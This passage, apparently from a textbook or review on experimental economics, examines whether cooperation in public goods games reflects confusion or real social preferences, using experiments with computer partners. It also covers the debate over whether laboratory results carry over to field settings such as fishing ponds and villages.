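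Palfrey and Prisbrey had no full explanation. A likely one is that changing the token value every round draws attention to the price of giving, as the lists of stakes did in Tokyo. If so, error rates were low at Caltech because the game made the right choice easy to see, and they would be higher in a standard game, where nothing prompts players to compare the two values. Most of the giving in the standard game could still be error, or it could be a kind of cooperation that grows only when everyone faces the same dilemma.

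The 1996 experiment used the same design with 48 economics students in Barcelona. Their cut-offs clustered around the selfish one, with roughly as many players above it as below. Choices were noisier among inexperienced players, and among players whose groupmates changed every round. In a standard game, extra noise shows up as extra giving, which Palfrey and Prisbrey think explains why Andreoni's Strangers gave more than his Partners.

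Average contributions did not fall over the ten rounds in Barcelona, because players less often gave when keeping paid more and also less often kept when giving paid more. When Palfrey and Prisbrey looked only at the rounds in which giving cost the player money, the usual decline reappeared, so what looks like a loss of goodwill can be players making fewer mistakes.

*Anomalous Behavior in Public Goods Experiments* (Palfrey and Prisbrey, 1997), the published analysis of the Caltech experiments, found that players got a small satisfaction from giving itself, which varied from person to person, but found no sign that they valued what others received. Anderson and colleagues had found the reverse. They point out that the two accounts predict different choices for only a few combinations of token values in Palfrey and Prisbrey's design, and that in the clearest case the player had less than two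 cents at stake. The design is good for measuring error but provides little evidence about which kind of generosity players felt. Because every group had four members, it also could not show the effect of group size that Anderson and colleagues relied on.

### Checking for random answers

Most experiments use the standard game, so researchers have to look for careless players in other ways. Struwe and colleagues compared the contributions in their experiment with a uniform distribution, in which every amount from 0 to 100 is equally likely. They used the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which finds the largest gap between the share of people who gave a certain amount or less and the share expected from random choice. They rejected random choice in every comparison (p < 0.0001).

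This rules out that everyone was guessing, but most people still could have been. Suppose that in a sample of 240, 70% choose at random and 30% give nothing. The largest gap is about 30 percentage points, so the test overwhelmingly rejects random choice, even though the average contribution of 35% comes entirely from the guessing players. Choices can also be non-uniform because players make expensive mistakes less often, as the error model predicts, or because they choose the middle when unsure. Comparing the spread of choices with and without real pay has a similar weakness, since careless players who all choose half make the spread smaller.

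Struwe and colleagues also asked people whether they had understood the game, and only 2.8% said they had not fully understood it. Leaving these people out did not change the results, but people who misunderstand a game usually don't know it.

Before choosing, everyone also had to state correctly how much moving a token to the group account took from their private account (1) and how much it earned each member (0.4). Someone can copy both numbers from the instructions without noticing that they lose 0.6 on each token they give.

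People's stated motives provide stronger evidence. Those who wanted to increase everyone's earnings gave 24 percentage points more than others, and those who distrusted the rest gave 15 points less. Pure guessing would not produce this pattern unless people made up a motive to fit the number they had typed, which is possible because the questions came after the choice.

All these checks are designed to detect inattention, but an attentive player can still misunderstand the payoffs. Someone who believes that giving everything earns them the most will read the instructions, answer the questions, and give everything each time, with no randomness in their choices.

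## Do players understand the game? Tests with computer partners

In the usual four-person game with a marginal per capita return of 0.5, a player whose three groupmates are computer programs loses half of every token they put into the pot, and no other person gains anything. Someone who knows this and still gives must have a reason other than kindness towards the group.

Experimenters use computer partners to find misunderstanding that attention checks miss. Some participants play with people and others with computers. Experimenters attribute gifts to computers to confusion, and the extra gifts to people to social motives such as generosity, fairness or, in a repeated game, the hope of getting something back. If players give an average of 10 tokens to people and 4 to computers, experimenters attribute 40% of the giving to confusion.

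### Paying players by rank

In *Cooperation in Public-Goods Experiments*, Andreoni (1995) kept human partners but removed the reward for cooperating. Groups of five played with 60 tokens each and a return of 0.5, but each player's cash depended only on how their game earnings ranked in the group. The player who earned the most in the game got 95 cents for the round, and the one who earned the least got 65. Giving nothing was still the best way to come first. The five prizes always added up to $4, so cooperating could not raise the group's total pay.

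Forty economics students played ten rounds this way, with new groupmates each round. Forty others played the ordinary game, and 40 more played the ordinary game and saw their rank, but their rank did not affect their pay.

| | Share of tokens given | Share of choices that gave anything |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary game | 44% | 72% |
| Ordinary game, players see their rank | 23% | 57% |
| Cash depends on rank | 13% | 26% |

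Andreoni counted every choice to give something as one act of cooperation, however small the gift. He attributed the giving under rank pay to confusion, which accounted for about a third of the cooperation in the ordinary game. He attributed another 43% to kindness, based on the difference in cooperation between the two conditions where players saw their rank. He could not classify the remaining 23%, because seeing one's rank may clear up confusion or make people competitive. Confusion therefore explains between 33% and 57% of cooperation, and Andreoni concluded that kindness and confusion matter about equally.

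That summary depends on counting choices instead of money. In tokens, players paid by rank gave 28% as much as ordinary players. Andreoni attributes another 23% of ordinary players' giving to kindness and could not classify the rest, which is nearly half. Showing people their rank was enough to halve what they gave, and the experiment does not show why.

Andreoni also warned that his method could overstate confusion, since paying by rank makes the game more complicated. One student who fully understood the rules gave nothing for five rounds and then gave everything, to "give others a chance", and the method counts him as confused.

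### Replacing the partners with computers

Houser and Kurzban (2002), in *Revisiting Kindness and Confusion in Public Goods Experiments*, had 20 Arizona students play in ordinary groups of four and 32 others each play with three computers. Before every choice, the students playing with computers saw how much the computers would give that round and a reminder that they could not change it. Over ten rounds, students gave 52.8% of their tokens when playing with people and 28.6% when playing with computers. By this comparison, confusion accounted for 54% of the giving.

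Giving to computers fell from 46% to 14%, while giving to people fell only from 62% to 51%. Houser and Kurzban conclude that fading confusion can explain the whole decline in the ordinary game. But by the same reasoning, kindness, measured as the gap between giving to people and giving to computers, more than doubled from 16 to 37 percentage points, which is hard to believe. Only five groups played with people, and their contributions fell by only about 20% over the ten rounds, compared with about 50% in Andreoni's ordinary game. Seeing the computers' gifts in advance may also have made the incentives easier to understand.

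*Can public goods experiments inform policy?* (Cotten, Ferraro and Vossler, 2005) describes a closer comparison that Paul Ferraro and Christian Vossler made with 160 students at Georgia State University. Each of the 80 students who played with computers had a "twin" among the 80 who played with people. The computers repeated the choices of the twin's groupmates, so both students saw the same history. A sealed envelope on each desk held the computers' choices, and students could open it at the end to check that the experimenters had told the truth. Over 25 rounds, students gave 32.5% of their endowment when playing with people and 16.8% when playing with computers, so confusion accounts for 52% of the giving to people.

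These students were still giving 10% to the computers in the last round. Their contributions had fallen largely because they copied the computers' falling contributions. A player who copies a group can give less every round without learning anything about the payoffs. Ferraro and Vossler (2010), in *The Source and Significance of Confusion in Public Goods Experiments*, conclude that confusion does not fade with repetition. The black-box players, who did learn from their earnings, had no groupmates to copy.

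Cotten and colleagues report two more comparisons. Cornell students in groups of 21 gave $2.14 of their $12 to people and $1.16 to computers, so confusion again accounts for 54% of what they gave to people. At the University of Tennessee, 53 students made ten one-shot decisions with different returns and group sizes. They gave 35% of their tokens to people and 27% to computers, so confusion accounts for about three quarters of what they gave to people.

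The Tennessee students also changed their gifts to computers when the payoffs changed. Doubling the return from 0.4 to 0.8 raised gifts by 4.7 tokens out of 25 among students playing with people, and by 5.0 among those playing with computers. Using an error model similar to the one by Anderson and colleagues, Cotten and colleagues estimated that students valued a dollar for another person at 5 to 15 cents, and a dollar for a computer at 4 to 16 cents. With so few students, the true values for people and computers could still differ a good deal. Even so, confused players apparently look for clues in any number that changes. This weakens one argument for generosity in the previous section, that error alone cannot make people give more when their gift benefits more people.

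Misunderstanding can distort treatment effects as well as the overall level of giving. In Tennessee, it increased giving more when the return was higher. It can also distort comparisons between people. Women in the Cornell experiment gave 92 cents more than men when they played with people and $1.24 more when they played with computers, so generosity probably does not explain the difference.

### What "half" means

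Four of these five estimates are close to half, although the designs have different flaws. In the computer experiments, a player could give to save the experimenter money or to avoid looking greedy. Under rank pay, the prizes are fixed, so giving can neither save the experimenter money nor benefit the group as a whole.

But an estimate that confusion explains half of giving does not mean that giving would halve if everyone understood. Some confused people would also give out of kindness if they understood, and the subtraction assigns their gifts to confusion alone. Suppose that a share $c$ of players give because they misunderstand, a share $k$ would give even if they understood, and the two traits are unrelated. Then

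$$\text{giving to computers} = c, \qquad \text{giving to people} = c + k - ck$$

If we treat Houser and Kurzban's averages as shares of people who give, $c$ is 0.286 and the total is 0.528, so $k$ is 0.34. Giving would then fall from 53% to 34% if nobody were confused, a drop of just over a third. The same calculation for Ferraro and Vossler's students gives a drop of 42%. The true drop depends on whether kind people are more or less likely than others to misunderstand the game, which none of these experiments measured.

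### The same types with computers as with people

Players can still be confused under the strategy method, even though they don't have to guess what others will give. Burton-Chellew, El Mouden and West (2016) used the method with computer partners in *Conditional cooperation and confusion in public-goods experiments* and found the same types of players as with human partners. About half were conditional cooperators, who gave more to the computers the more the computers gave.

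Players who misunderstood how to earn the most cooperated more. *What Drives Conditional Cooperation in Public Good Games* reports that this misunderstanding was more common among conditional cooperators than among free riders.

Players who misread the payoffs in a particular way would produce this pattern. In the first example of the public goods game, when the other three players give everything, a player earns 40 by giving everything and 50 by keeping everything. But a player may instead compare the 40 each earns when all four give everything with the 20 each earns when all four give nothing, and conclude that giving earns more when the others give. Some of Ferraro and Vossler's students described giving everything as the best choice if everyone did it, but a "risky" one. Economists call a game that really works this way an assurance game. A player who mistakes the public goods game for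 one will match the others out of pure self-interest, whether they are people or machines.

*The Strategy Method Risks Conflating Confusion with a Social Preference* (2022) repeated the test with 845 participants in Lausanne, nearly all under 26. Each filled in the strategy-method form twice, once for a group of people and once for a group of computers that would choose at random. Before the computer game, they had to click a button to confirm they understood that they were alone with the computer.

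| | With people | With computers |
|---|---|---|
| Average contribution | 34% | 30% |
| Conditional cooperators | 76% | 69% |
| Free riders | 10% | 17% |

Only 7% of participants cooperated conditionally with people and gave nothing to computers, as a player who understands the game and cares about fairness should. This figure underestimates how many people have social motives, because it excludes a player who gives generously to people and one token to a computer. Filling in the same form twice may also encourage people to repeat their answers. Of those who gave anything to people, 24% entered the same 21 numbers for computers. However, average gifts to computers were 89% as large as those to people, so the difference is small even without the strict definition.

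The 89% is far above the estimates of about half from repeated games. Inexperience may explain part of the gap, but the form probably contributes too. It shows a player 21 possible contributions by the others with an empty box beside each, and someone unsure what to do can easily infer that their answers should vary. When the boxes already contained zeros, 30% of 64 participants gave nothing to the computers, but when they already contained the maximum, only one of 64 did. The meta-analysis that classed 61% of people as conditional cooperators used the same method, so we cannot tell from it how many people match others because they care about fairness.

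### A dispute over one question

Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Confusion cannot explain cooperative behavior in public goods games*, argued that misunderstanding comes from poor training. They gave players extra practice and required them to answer every quiz question correctly before starting. These players gave significantly more to people than to computers, and the mix of player types differed too. Only 2.5% of players in the first experiment and 4% in the second got a new test question wrong, which asked how much to give to maximize one's own benefit when the others had contributed 30 units.

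Strømland, Koppel and colleagues replied in the same journal with *Confusion remains an important issue in public goods game experiments* (2024). They pointed out that in the second experiment, 74% of these trained players still failed the question that Burton-Chellew, El Mouden and West had used, which asks whether the contribution that earns a player the most depends on what the others give. The correct answer is no. Wang and colleagues had dismissed this question as not directly relevant to misunderstanding the game, but Strømland and colleagues argued that anyone who understands the game should answer both questions correctly. A player who gets the older one wrong may think, for instance, that their own choice can influence what others do in the same round.

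To answer the newer question, a player who has just practiced calculating payoffs can work out the best reply to a contribution of 30 without noticing that the answer would be the same for 0 or 60. The older question asks for that general rule, which players need to fill in a strategy-method form sensibly. But it is more abstract, and its wording may confuse some people who would choose correctly in each specific case. Burton-Chellew and Guérin asked almost the same question with four possible answers, "No", "Yes", "Sometimes" and "Do not know". If Wang and colleagues used that format too, people who picked at random would be wrong 75% of the time, so an error rate of 74% would suggest confusion about the question more than a shared false belief.

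Results from other experiments lie between these extremes.

| Players | What they had to know | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Economics students, after ten rounds (Andreoni) | The choice that earns the most in two examples | 5% |
| Tennessee students, with $1.50 for a correct answer | The choice that earns a selfish player the most | 25% |
| Georgia State students | The choice that earns a selfish player the most | 30% |
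| 2,042 people in a 2017 experiment, after a quiz | Similar to Wang and colleagues' question | About 40% |
| Online players in a study of fast and slow decisions | The best choice for oneself and the best for the group | 46% |
| Players in a 21-laboratory repeat of that study | The best choice for oneself and the best for the group | 36% |

The 2017 experiment by Toke Fosgaard and colleagues weakens Wang and colleagues' case the most. Its players had also passed a quiz, yet ten times as many failed a similar question. Those who failed also fell into the behavioral types in different proportions from those who passed. Wang and colleagues had found no such relationship, but they had only 72 players.

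Fosgaard and Wengström (2024) made their own objection in a second letter, *Insufficient evidence to conclude that confusion cannot explain cooperative behavior*. Wang, Li and colleagues maintained in *Reply to Fosgaard and Wengström* that confusion should not be used to explain cooperation in these games.

In Wang and colleagues' comparison, trained players gave more to people than to computers, which supports the view that they have social motives. *The Strategy Method Risks Conflating Confusion with a Social Preference* explicitly accepts that social preferences may exist and that confusion does not explain everything, so this is not really in dispute. But the claim that confusion cannot explain cooperation goes too far, because the trained players still gave more to computers when the computers gave more.

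The last two figures in the table come from *Is intuition really cooperative?* (Isler, Maule and Starmer, 2018), which examines whether misunderstanding could make people seem to cooperate by instinct. If people who have to decide in ten seconds understand less, they may give more by mistake. Isler and colleagues put time limits on the comprehension questions as well as on the contributions, and paid only people who kept to them. They concluded that misunderstanding did not explain why players under time pressure gave more. Recalde and colleagues concluded the opposite from games where players could mistakenly give too much or too little, which separates error from generosity more directly.

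### Do people treat computers as partners?

People who give to computers may understand the payoffs but respond to a computer as if it were a person. Wang and colleagues suggest that social norms may be the main motive for this giving. A player who always tries to do their share may keep doing so when the groupmates are programs. In one experiment, people who agreed they had treated the computers "as if they were playing with humans" gave them more.

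That correlation does not settle whether players understand the game, because a player who wrongly believes that matching others earns more money would also treat computers and people alike, and would say so.

Other evidence distinguishes the two explanations better. If players are being decent to machines, those who understand the payoffs should give as much to computers as those who don't. Burton-Chellew, El Mouden and West instead found that differences in understanding could explain how people behaved with both human and computer partners. Clearer instructions should also make no difference to someone who is following a norm, but Ferraro and Vossler found that modified instructions substantially reduced confusion. Finally, a quarter of the Tennessee students gave the wrong answer when asked what a person who cared only about money would do, a question on which feelings about computers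 have no bearing.

Some players may not have believed that their partners were computers. The sealed envelopes should have reassured the students in Georgia and Tennessee, and the Lausanne laboratory forbids deception. *The Strategy Method Risks Conflating Confusion with a Social Preference* adds that people who distrust the instructions may also doubt that they are playing with real people when told they are.

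It makes a similar reply to the argument about norms. If people give to a machine out of a habit of cooperating, they may give to an anonymous stranger for the same reason, and the gift is then poor evidence that they care what the stranger earns. This is correct, but a habit and a misreading of the payoffs still have different implications, because people bring habits from ordinary life, whereas a mistake about tokens and multipliers exists only in the laboratory.

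### Explaining the game better

The simplest way to test whether confusion affects giving is to explain the incentives to players. Experimenters in Munich told 45 of 93 students that a player earns the most by giving nothing, whatever the others do, and that the group earns the most if everyone gives everything. They added that players who give more than their groupmates end up with less. The other 48 students read the standard instructions.

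In the strategy method, 67% of the students with the extra explanation were conditional cooperators, compared with 60% of the others. When they had to choose a single amount, the students with the extra explanation contributed slightly less, 8.0 tokens out of 20 compared with 9.2. The 95% interval for the difference runs from 3.9 tokens less to 1.5 more. This just rules out a halving of contributions, but not the fall of about a third (3.3 tokens) that the calculation above predicts from Houser and Kurzban's data.

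The explanation may also have taught the students little. Those who received it got 81% of the control questions right, and those who did not got 75%, a difference that was not significant. The experiment is therefore weaker evidence that confusion is rare than that many people give after hearing exactly why giving costs them money.

A small classroom trial had a similar result. Cotten and colleagues told 25 environmental economics students that the game was about voluntary contributions to a public good and that giving nothing was perfectly reasonable. Only three then failed to identify the choice that would earn a selfish player the most. Contributions still started at about 50% and fell only to 40% by the tenth round. The trial had no comparison group with standard instructions, and environmental economics students may care more than most people about public goods.

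Players also respond to whether their cooperation is useful. When experimenters varied the returns from giving, about a quarter of participants reliably matched others' contributions, but only when matching made the group better off. Someone who thinks that matching always pays would do it at any return. This is the best evidence that some conditional cooperation is deliberate. The test is worth repeating with computer partners, though, because people playing with computers in the Tennessee experiment also gave more when the returns rose.

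Bayer, Renner and Sausgruber (2012) also conclude that confusion and learning do not fully explain cooperation and its decline. Simple learning could not produce the pattern of contributions over time that other researchers attribute to conditional cooperators.

### Mistakes that reduce cooperation

In a long repeated game, cooperating can be the selfish choice, so a player who misunderstands the game may cooperate too little. Duffy, Hopkins and Kornienko (2026), in *Facing the Grim Truth*, tested this with a prisoner's dilemma that continued after each round with a known probability $\delta$. The opponent was a computer that cooperated until the player defected and then defected for good, the plan Nash described in his comments on the RAND game. The players knew the computer's plan, so they did not have to guess its moves.

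Each round paid 75 points for mutual cooperation, 30 for mutual defection, 120 for defecting on a cooperator and 15 for cooperating with a defector. A player who always cooperates expects to earn $75/(1-\delta)$, and one who defects from the start expects $120 + 30\delta/(1-\delta)$. These are equal when $\delta$ is 0.5, so the player should cooperate in every round if $\delta$ is higher and defect in every round if it is lower.

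| Chance of another round | Expected points from always cooperating | Expected points from always defecting | Students who cooperated in round 1 | Online workers who cooperated in round 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 83 | 123 | 10% | 26% |
| 70% | 250 | 190 | 76% | 74% |

When another round was unlikely, players' mistakes looked like cooperation. When it was likely, about a quarter of players lost 60 expected points by defecting at once, which would look like selfishness or distrust in a game between two people. In another group of students, 22% defected at once when the chance of another round was 85%, losing 210 points on average. Across all the games, first-round errors still raised cooperation more than they lowered it.

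In each of the three samples, only 1 to 3% of players made the best choice every time. That is a demanding standard, because a player with a 2% chance of error on each choice has only about a 13% chance of making 100 choices without a mistake. But even with some errors allowed, only 3 to 8% made the best choice at least about 95% of the time.

Two kinds of mistake were especially common. Between 40% and 54% of players cooperated at least once after defecting, although they knew that the computer would not cooperate again in that game and that each such choice lost them 15 points. Wanting to be decent to a partner is unlikely to explain this, particularly as players did it less with experience. Many players also began by cooperating and then defected in a later round, apparently because they guessed that the game was about to end, and they did this more often with experience. This was a mistake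 because the chance of another round never changed, so if cooperating was worthwhile at the start, it was still worthwhile later.

The robot experiment shows that defecting after mutual cooperation can be a deliberate bet that the game is about to end, made by a player who has no doubts about the partner. Researchers who study pairs of people often treat such a defection as a slip or a sign that trust has broken down. Players who scored higher on a test of careful reasoning less often made the mistake of cooperating after defecting, but they seemed, if anything, more inclined to bet on the game ending.

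Students' first-round cooperation with a computer rose much more steeply with the chance of another round than it does in experiments between people. People in those experiments therefore probably fail to cooperate partly because of uncertainty about their partner, which a computer with a published strategy removes, and partly because of errors that they make even against such a computer.

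## What has to hold for a laboratory result to carry over

A player who understands a public goods game and contributes out of goodwill may still contribute nothing when facing a similar choice outside the laboratory. Levitt and List (2007), in *What Do Laboratory Experiments Measuring Social Preferences Reveal About the Real World?*, argue that this can happen even if the player still cares about the same things.

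### One person in two places

In their model, a person who chooses an action $a$ gets

$$U_i(a, v, n, s) = M_i(a, v, n, s) + W_i(a, v)$$

$W$ is the action's effect on the person's wealth, and $M$ is a moral payoff. The moral payoff is lower if the action harms others more, if the norm against it ($n$) is stronger, or if other people scrutinize it more closely ($s$). The stakes $v$ affect both terms, because a larger sum is more tempting to keep and its loss hurts others more.

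In the earlier two-person public goods game, keeping the money gains a player 50 cents and costs the partner 150. Suppose Maria minds each dollar her partner loses as much as losing 20 cents herself. Breaking a norm of sharing bothers her as much as losing 15 cents, and doing it in front of an experimenter bothers her as much as losing another 20. The table shows what follows from these invented numbers, in cents.

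| Situation | Gain from keeping | Harm to partner | Norm | Scrutiny | Total moral cost | Maria's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory | 50 | 30 | 15 | 20 | 65 | Contributes |
| Nobody watching | 50 | 30 | 15 | 0 | 45 | Keeps |
| Nobody watching, stronger norm | 50 | 30 | 35 | 0 | 65 | Contributes |
| Laboratory, ten times the stakes | 500 | 300 | 15 | 20 | 335 | Keeps |

Maria has the same preferences in every row. Her contribution in the laboratory is deliberate and costs her money, but an experimenter who concluded from it that she shares with strangers would be wrong about the second row.

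If a researcher knows how the laboratory and the field differ, the model predicts the direction of the bias in laboratory results, but it does not determine the size of any moral cost. A researcher who chooses the scrutiny term after seeing the data can explain any gap between laboratory and field, so each factor needs its own evidence.

Levitt and List's main evidence on scrutiny is List's experiment with sports-card dealers. In the laboratory, dealers supplied better cards to buyers who offered more, although nothing obliged them to. List then sent buyers to dealers at a card show who did not know about the experiment. Quality had little relation to price there, unless buyers could have the cards graded and the dealer could hope for repeat business.

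Levitt and List also cite a dictator game in which 22 of 48 people gave at least $3 out of $10. When the experimenter could not tell who had given what, only 12 of 77 gave that much. Two other teams collected data that cast doubt on this result.

### Who takes part, and what they can do

People who volunteer for experiments may differ from those who do not. *On the Generalizability of Experimental Results in Economics* (Al-Ubaydli and List, 2013) describes a study of 892 economics students by Slonim and colleagues. Students who came to a laboratory session had less money to spend and more free time, were more interested in economics, and volunteered for good causes more often than those who stayed away. But experiments on students do not always overstate goodwill. Chief executives in Costa Rica were more trusting and more trustworthy in a laboratory game than Costa Rican students were.

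Context is a second difference, and experimenters control only part of it. When researchers ran nearly identical games in 15 small-scale societies, behavior varied widely. The instructions didn't mention a *harambee*, a village collection for a road or a school, but the Orma of Kenya recognized the public goods game as one and gave generously.

Laboratory games also restrict what people can do. A dictator has to divide the money, whereas someone who does not want to give to a panhandler can cross the street. When experimenters let people avoid the dictator game, many who would have shared in it opted out, and some paid to do so. Dictators also gave little when the rules let them either give money to the other player or take it. In a standard public goods game, too, players can give but not take.

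Finally, a laboratory session usually lasts an hour or two. In a field experiment by Gneezy and List, workers who received an unexpectedly generous wage worked harder for the first few hours, but over the following days they did no more than workers paid the ordinary wage. An hour in a laboratory would have measured only the early increase in effort.

Levitt and List accept that some of these differences may make people cooperate less in the laboratory than outside it. Laboratory players are usually strangers who cannot talk, and people may behave far better in front of their children or friends.

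### Camerer's reply

Levitt and List had written that researchers who interpret laboratory data assume the findings extend to the world outside. The economist Colin Camerer replied in 2010 that most experiments don't need this assumption. A theory meant to apply to everybody also applies to students in a laboratory, so an experiment can test it there. He calls the question of whether the laboratory generalizes "both irrelevant and often unknowable and distracting" when the goal is to understand general principles (quoted in Kessler and Vesterlund 2015, *The External Validity of Laboratory Experiments*). In his view, only an experiment meant to guide a particular policy has to forecast a particular setting.

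Kessler and Vesterlund object that a principle of behavior isn't general if it holds only in the laboratory. This seems right for findings that support a theory. A single experiment can refute the theory that everyone is selfish, as long as the players understood the game, but supporting the theory that most people reciprocate takes evidence from more than one kind of setting.

Camerer's second argument is that no single field setting is the one to match, since card shows, offices and villages are all equally "the field". Kessler and Vesterlund report his comparison of estimates of people's preferences for avoiding losses and for immediate rewards. The estimates varied about as much from one laboratory to another, or from one field setting to another, as they did between laboratory and field. Experiments on giving lend his argument some support. In *Bridging the gap between the economics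 lab and the field*, Wang and Navarro-Martinez (2023) made a dictator game resemble a street collection step by step, which improved its predictions of who gave to the collector but not of who looked into volunteering.

Camerer also argues that laboratory and field results agree when the two settings are closely matched, but the two sides disagree about the facts. He reanalyzed the sports-card data, focusing on the part where he thought the laboratory most closely matched the card show. Some of List's results went from statistically significant to marginally significant, and in some conditions dealers at the show rewarded high offers more than dealers in the laboratory did.

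Al-Ubaydli and List reply that Camerer discarded hundreds of observations and used unusual tests. They add that local dealers, who have a reputation to protect, should reward high offers at the show, so finding that they did is no objection. Their first point has force, because discarding most of the data makes almost any result less significant. They say Camerer accepts that dealers delivered lower quality at the show than in the laboratory for the same prices. The level of generosity therefore did not carry over, and the dispute is about whether dealers' response to higher offers did.

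The two sides also disagree about which features of a laboratory an experimenter can remove. Camerer thinks only observation is unavoidable. Al-Ubaydli and List think consent is too, because everyone in an announced experiment has agreed to take part, and those who agree may differ from those who don't. To reduce this selection, Camerer suggests paying people more to turn up, or studying groups in which nearly everyone agrees. Al-Ubaydli and List say they have found little sign of it in their own announced field experiments.

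Much of the remaining disagreement is about what the games are for. Levitt and List object to using them to estimate how much people care about others, while Camerer mostly defends them as tests of theories, and both can be right. In *Don't Give Up on Lab Experiments* (2026), List now argues that laboratory and field experiments estimate different quantities and that economists need both.

### When the size carries over, and when only the direction does

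In 2009, Falk and Heckman, in *Lab Experiments are a Major Source of Knowledge in the Social Sciences*, defended experiments against the charge that they lack realism. Kessler and Vesterlund use their framework to separate two claims. Suppose that an outcome depends on many causes,

$$Y = f(X_1, X_2, \dots, X_N)$$

and that an experimenter changes $X_1$ while holding the others fixed. The size of the effect carries over to a setting where the other causes differ only if $X_1$ works separately from them and in a straight line. Its direction carries over under weaker conditions: more of $X_1$ must always push $Y$ the same way, and the other causes must not reverse the push.

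For example, let the average contribution be $5 + 10m + 4s$ tokens, where $m$ is the return and $s$ is 1 under scrutiny, as in the laboratory, and 0 otherwise. Raising the return from 0.4 to 0.6 adds 2 tokens with or without scrutiny, so the laboratory estimate of the effect is correct even though laboratory contributions are 4 tokens too high. If the average is $5 + 10m(1+s)$ instead, the same change adds 4 tokens in the laboratory and 2 outside, so only the direction of the effect carries over.

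Levitt and List accept that the direction of a laboratory effect will usually carry over, and Kessler and Vesterlund know of no evidence that the differences under debate reverse it. But Kessler and Vesterlund themselves describe a reversal involving all-pay auctions, in which every bidder pays their bid whether or not they win. In theory and in laboratory experiments, these auctions raised more for charity than other methods did. They raised less in the field, where potential donors could decline to take part, so a charity that relied on the experiments would have raised less money. Kessler and Vesterlund attribute the reversal to a gap in the experimenters' model rather than to laboratory methods. If every reversal is explained that way, however, no reversal can be evidence against laboratory methods.

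The game theorist Ken Binmore proposed a different test in 1999. He expected economic theory to predict behavior in an experiment only if the task is simple and looks simple to the players, the incentives are adequate, and players have enough time to learn by trial and error. One-shot public goods games give players no time to learn, and the quiz results in the previous section suggest that many players don't find the task simple.

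Binmore thought the same limits apply outside the laboratory. People who decide once, quickly and for small sums, as when they choose whether to give to a collector at the door, do not meet his conditions either. An experiment with inexperienced players may represent them better than one with forty rounds of practice. But meeting the conditions does not guarantee that a result carries over. List's dealers were trading real cards, as they did in their business, and they still delivered better quality when they knew researchers were watching.

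### Cooperation at a fishing pond

The best test of whether levels of cooperation carry over is *From the lab to the field* (Stoop, Noussair and van Soest, 2012), which ran a public goods game with recreational fishermen at a privately owned pond. Each group earned more when its members caught fewer fish, so leaving fish in the water took the place of contributing tokens, but the fishermen did not cooperate at all.

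Stoop and colleagues then ran further treatments to find out why, and found that the activity made the difference. Cooperation disappeared when it meant fishing less. Neither the fishermen themselves nor the place was the reason. As Al-Ubaydli and List describe the results, people behaved much the same in the laboratory and at the pond when they played the game in the same way. The fishermen knew that they were in an experiment, so scrutiny was not enough to make them cooperate.

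Al-Ubaydli and List say that the change of task makes no difference in theory, but that holds only if the stated payoffs are all that fishermen care about. If leaving a fish costs a fisherman 1 euro and brings the rest of the group 3, someone who values the others' money at more than a third of their own should leave it. If catching the fish is also worth 2 euros in enjoyment, leaving it costs 3, and only someone who cares about the others at least as much as about themselves would do it. Someone who values the others' money at half their own would therefore cooperate in a game with tokens but not when fishing.

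On this reading, the fishermen were as kind at the pond as in the laboratory but had to give up more to be kind. Or perhaps nobody at a pond where people come to catch fish thinks it wrong to catch them. Stoop and colleagues' abstract reports the effect of the activity but not which of these reasons explains it.

Gneezy, Haruvy and Yafe found a similar result in a restaurant. Students in the laboratory were reluctant to impose costs on one another, but students from the same population showed no such restraint at a real restaurant, where ordering more raised the others' bills. The researchers suspected that the unfamiliar task had confused the laboratory players, but it may also have mattered that a good meal, like fishing, has a value that tokens lack.

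Noussair, van Soest and Stoop found selfish behavior again in *Cooperation in a Dynamic Fishing Game* (2015), where overfishing could exhaust the stock. Groups would do best by saving the heaviest fishing for the last period, whereas selfish players should use up the fish at once, and the fishermen's behavior strongly supported the selfish prediction. Since both experiments involve recreational fishermen, they are better evidence about fishing than about field settings in general. But they do show that a 40% contribution in tokens cannot predict how much people will give up of something they enjoy.

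### Knowing who is in the group

Levitt and List expect people to behave better when they are less anonymous. They cite an experiment in which more people gave to a public good as their choices became less anonymous to the experimenter and to other participants. Al-Ubaydli and List cite a field experiment by Yoeli and colleagues in which making people's choices observable tripled participation in a public good, more than four times the effect of offering $25.

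Such comparisons usually change both whether others can see what a person chose and whether the person knows who the others are. Hoenow (2025), in *Disclosing Group Members' Identities Reduces Cooperation*, changed only the second. In ten Namibian villages, 144 people played one round in groups of four, with 10 coins each and a return of 0.5. The average payment was worth more than a day's farm wages. Half the players sat with their groupmates and knew who they were. The other half could see eleven possible groupmates but never learned which three they were playing with. Everybody chose in private, and the experimenters handled the choices only by number.

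Players who knew their groupmates gave 3.31 coins on average, and those who did not gave 4.44. The 95% interval for the difference runs from 2.3 coins fewer to 0.1 more, which does not quite rule out chance. The gap was wider among the 114 people who answered both comprehension questions correctly (2.92 coins against 4.70), so misunderstanding is unlikely to be the cause.

Players gave more when they knew that friends or relatives were in their group. Groups made up entirely of friends and relatives gave about as much as players who did not know who was in their group, so the shortfall among players who did know came from groups with fewer close ties. Perhaps players who do not know who is in their group give in case a cousin is among them. Hoenow also suggests that they may think of the group simply as fellow villagers, while a player who sees three particular neighbors may think of rivals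 for land. His data are not enough to tell which explanation is right. Expectations do not explain the gap, because players in both conditions expected others to give about 6 coins.

The result is consistent with the evidence that people give more when others can see their choices, since nobody could see them in either condition. But it shows that a single term for scrutiny is too crude. Someone applying an anonymous game to neighbors who share a forest cannot assume that the neighbors will cooperate more because they know one another, or less because no experimenter is there.

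### Punishment in 360 versions of the game

If levels of cooperation depend this much on the setting, the case for small laboratory games rests largely on treatment effects. For 25 years, experimenters have studied one of these, the effect of letting players punish one another. *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games* (Alsobay, Rand and colleagues, 2025) tested it across 360 versions of the public goods game with 7,100 people recruited online.

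The experiment varied 14 features of the game at once. Groups had 2 to 20 players, games lasted 1 to 30 rounds, and the marginal per capita return ranged from 0.06 to 0.7. Other features included whether players could talk, reward one another or see each other's earnings, and whether they knew which round was the last. The versions came in pairs that were identical except that only one allowed punishment. A first wave ran 320 versions once each to find patterns, and a second ran 40 new versions 8 to 12 times each to test those patterns.

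| | Without punishment | With punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Contributions, first wave | 73% | 80% |
| Contributions, second wave | 74% | 82% |
| Group earnings, first wave | 0.71 | 0.63 |
| Group earnings, second wave | 0.72 | 0.68 |

The earnings figures run from 0, if nobody contributes, to 1, if everybody contributes everything. Punishment increased contributions by about the same amount in both waves, but on average it lowered earnings, because both the punisher and the punished lose money.

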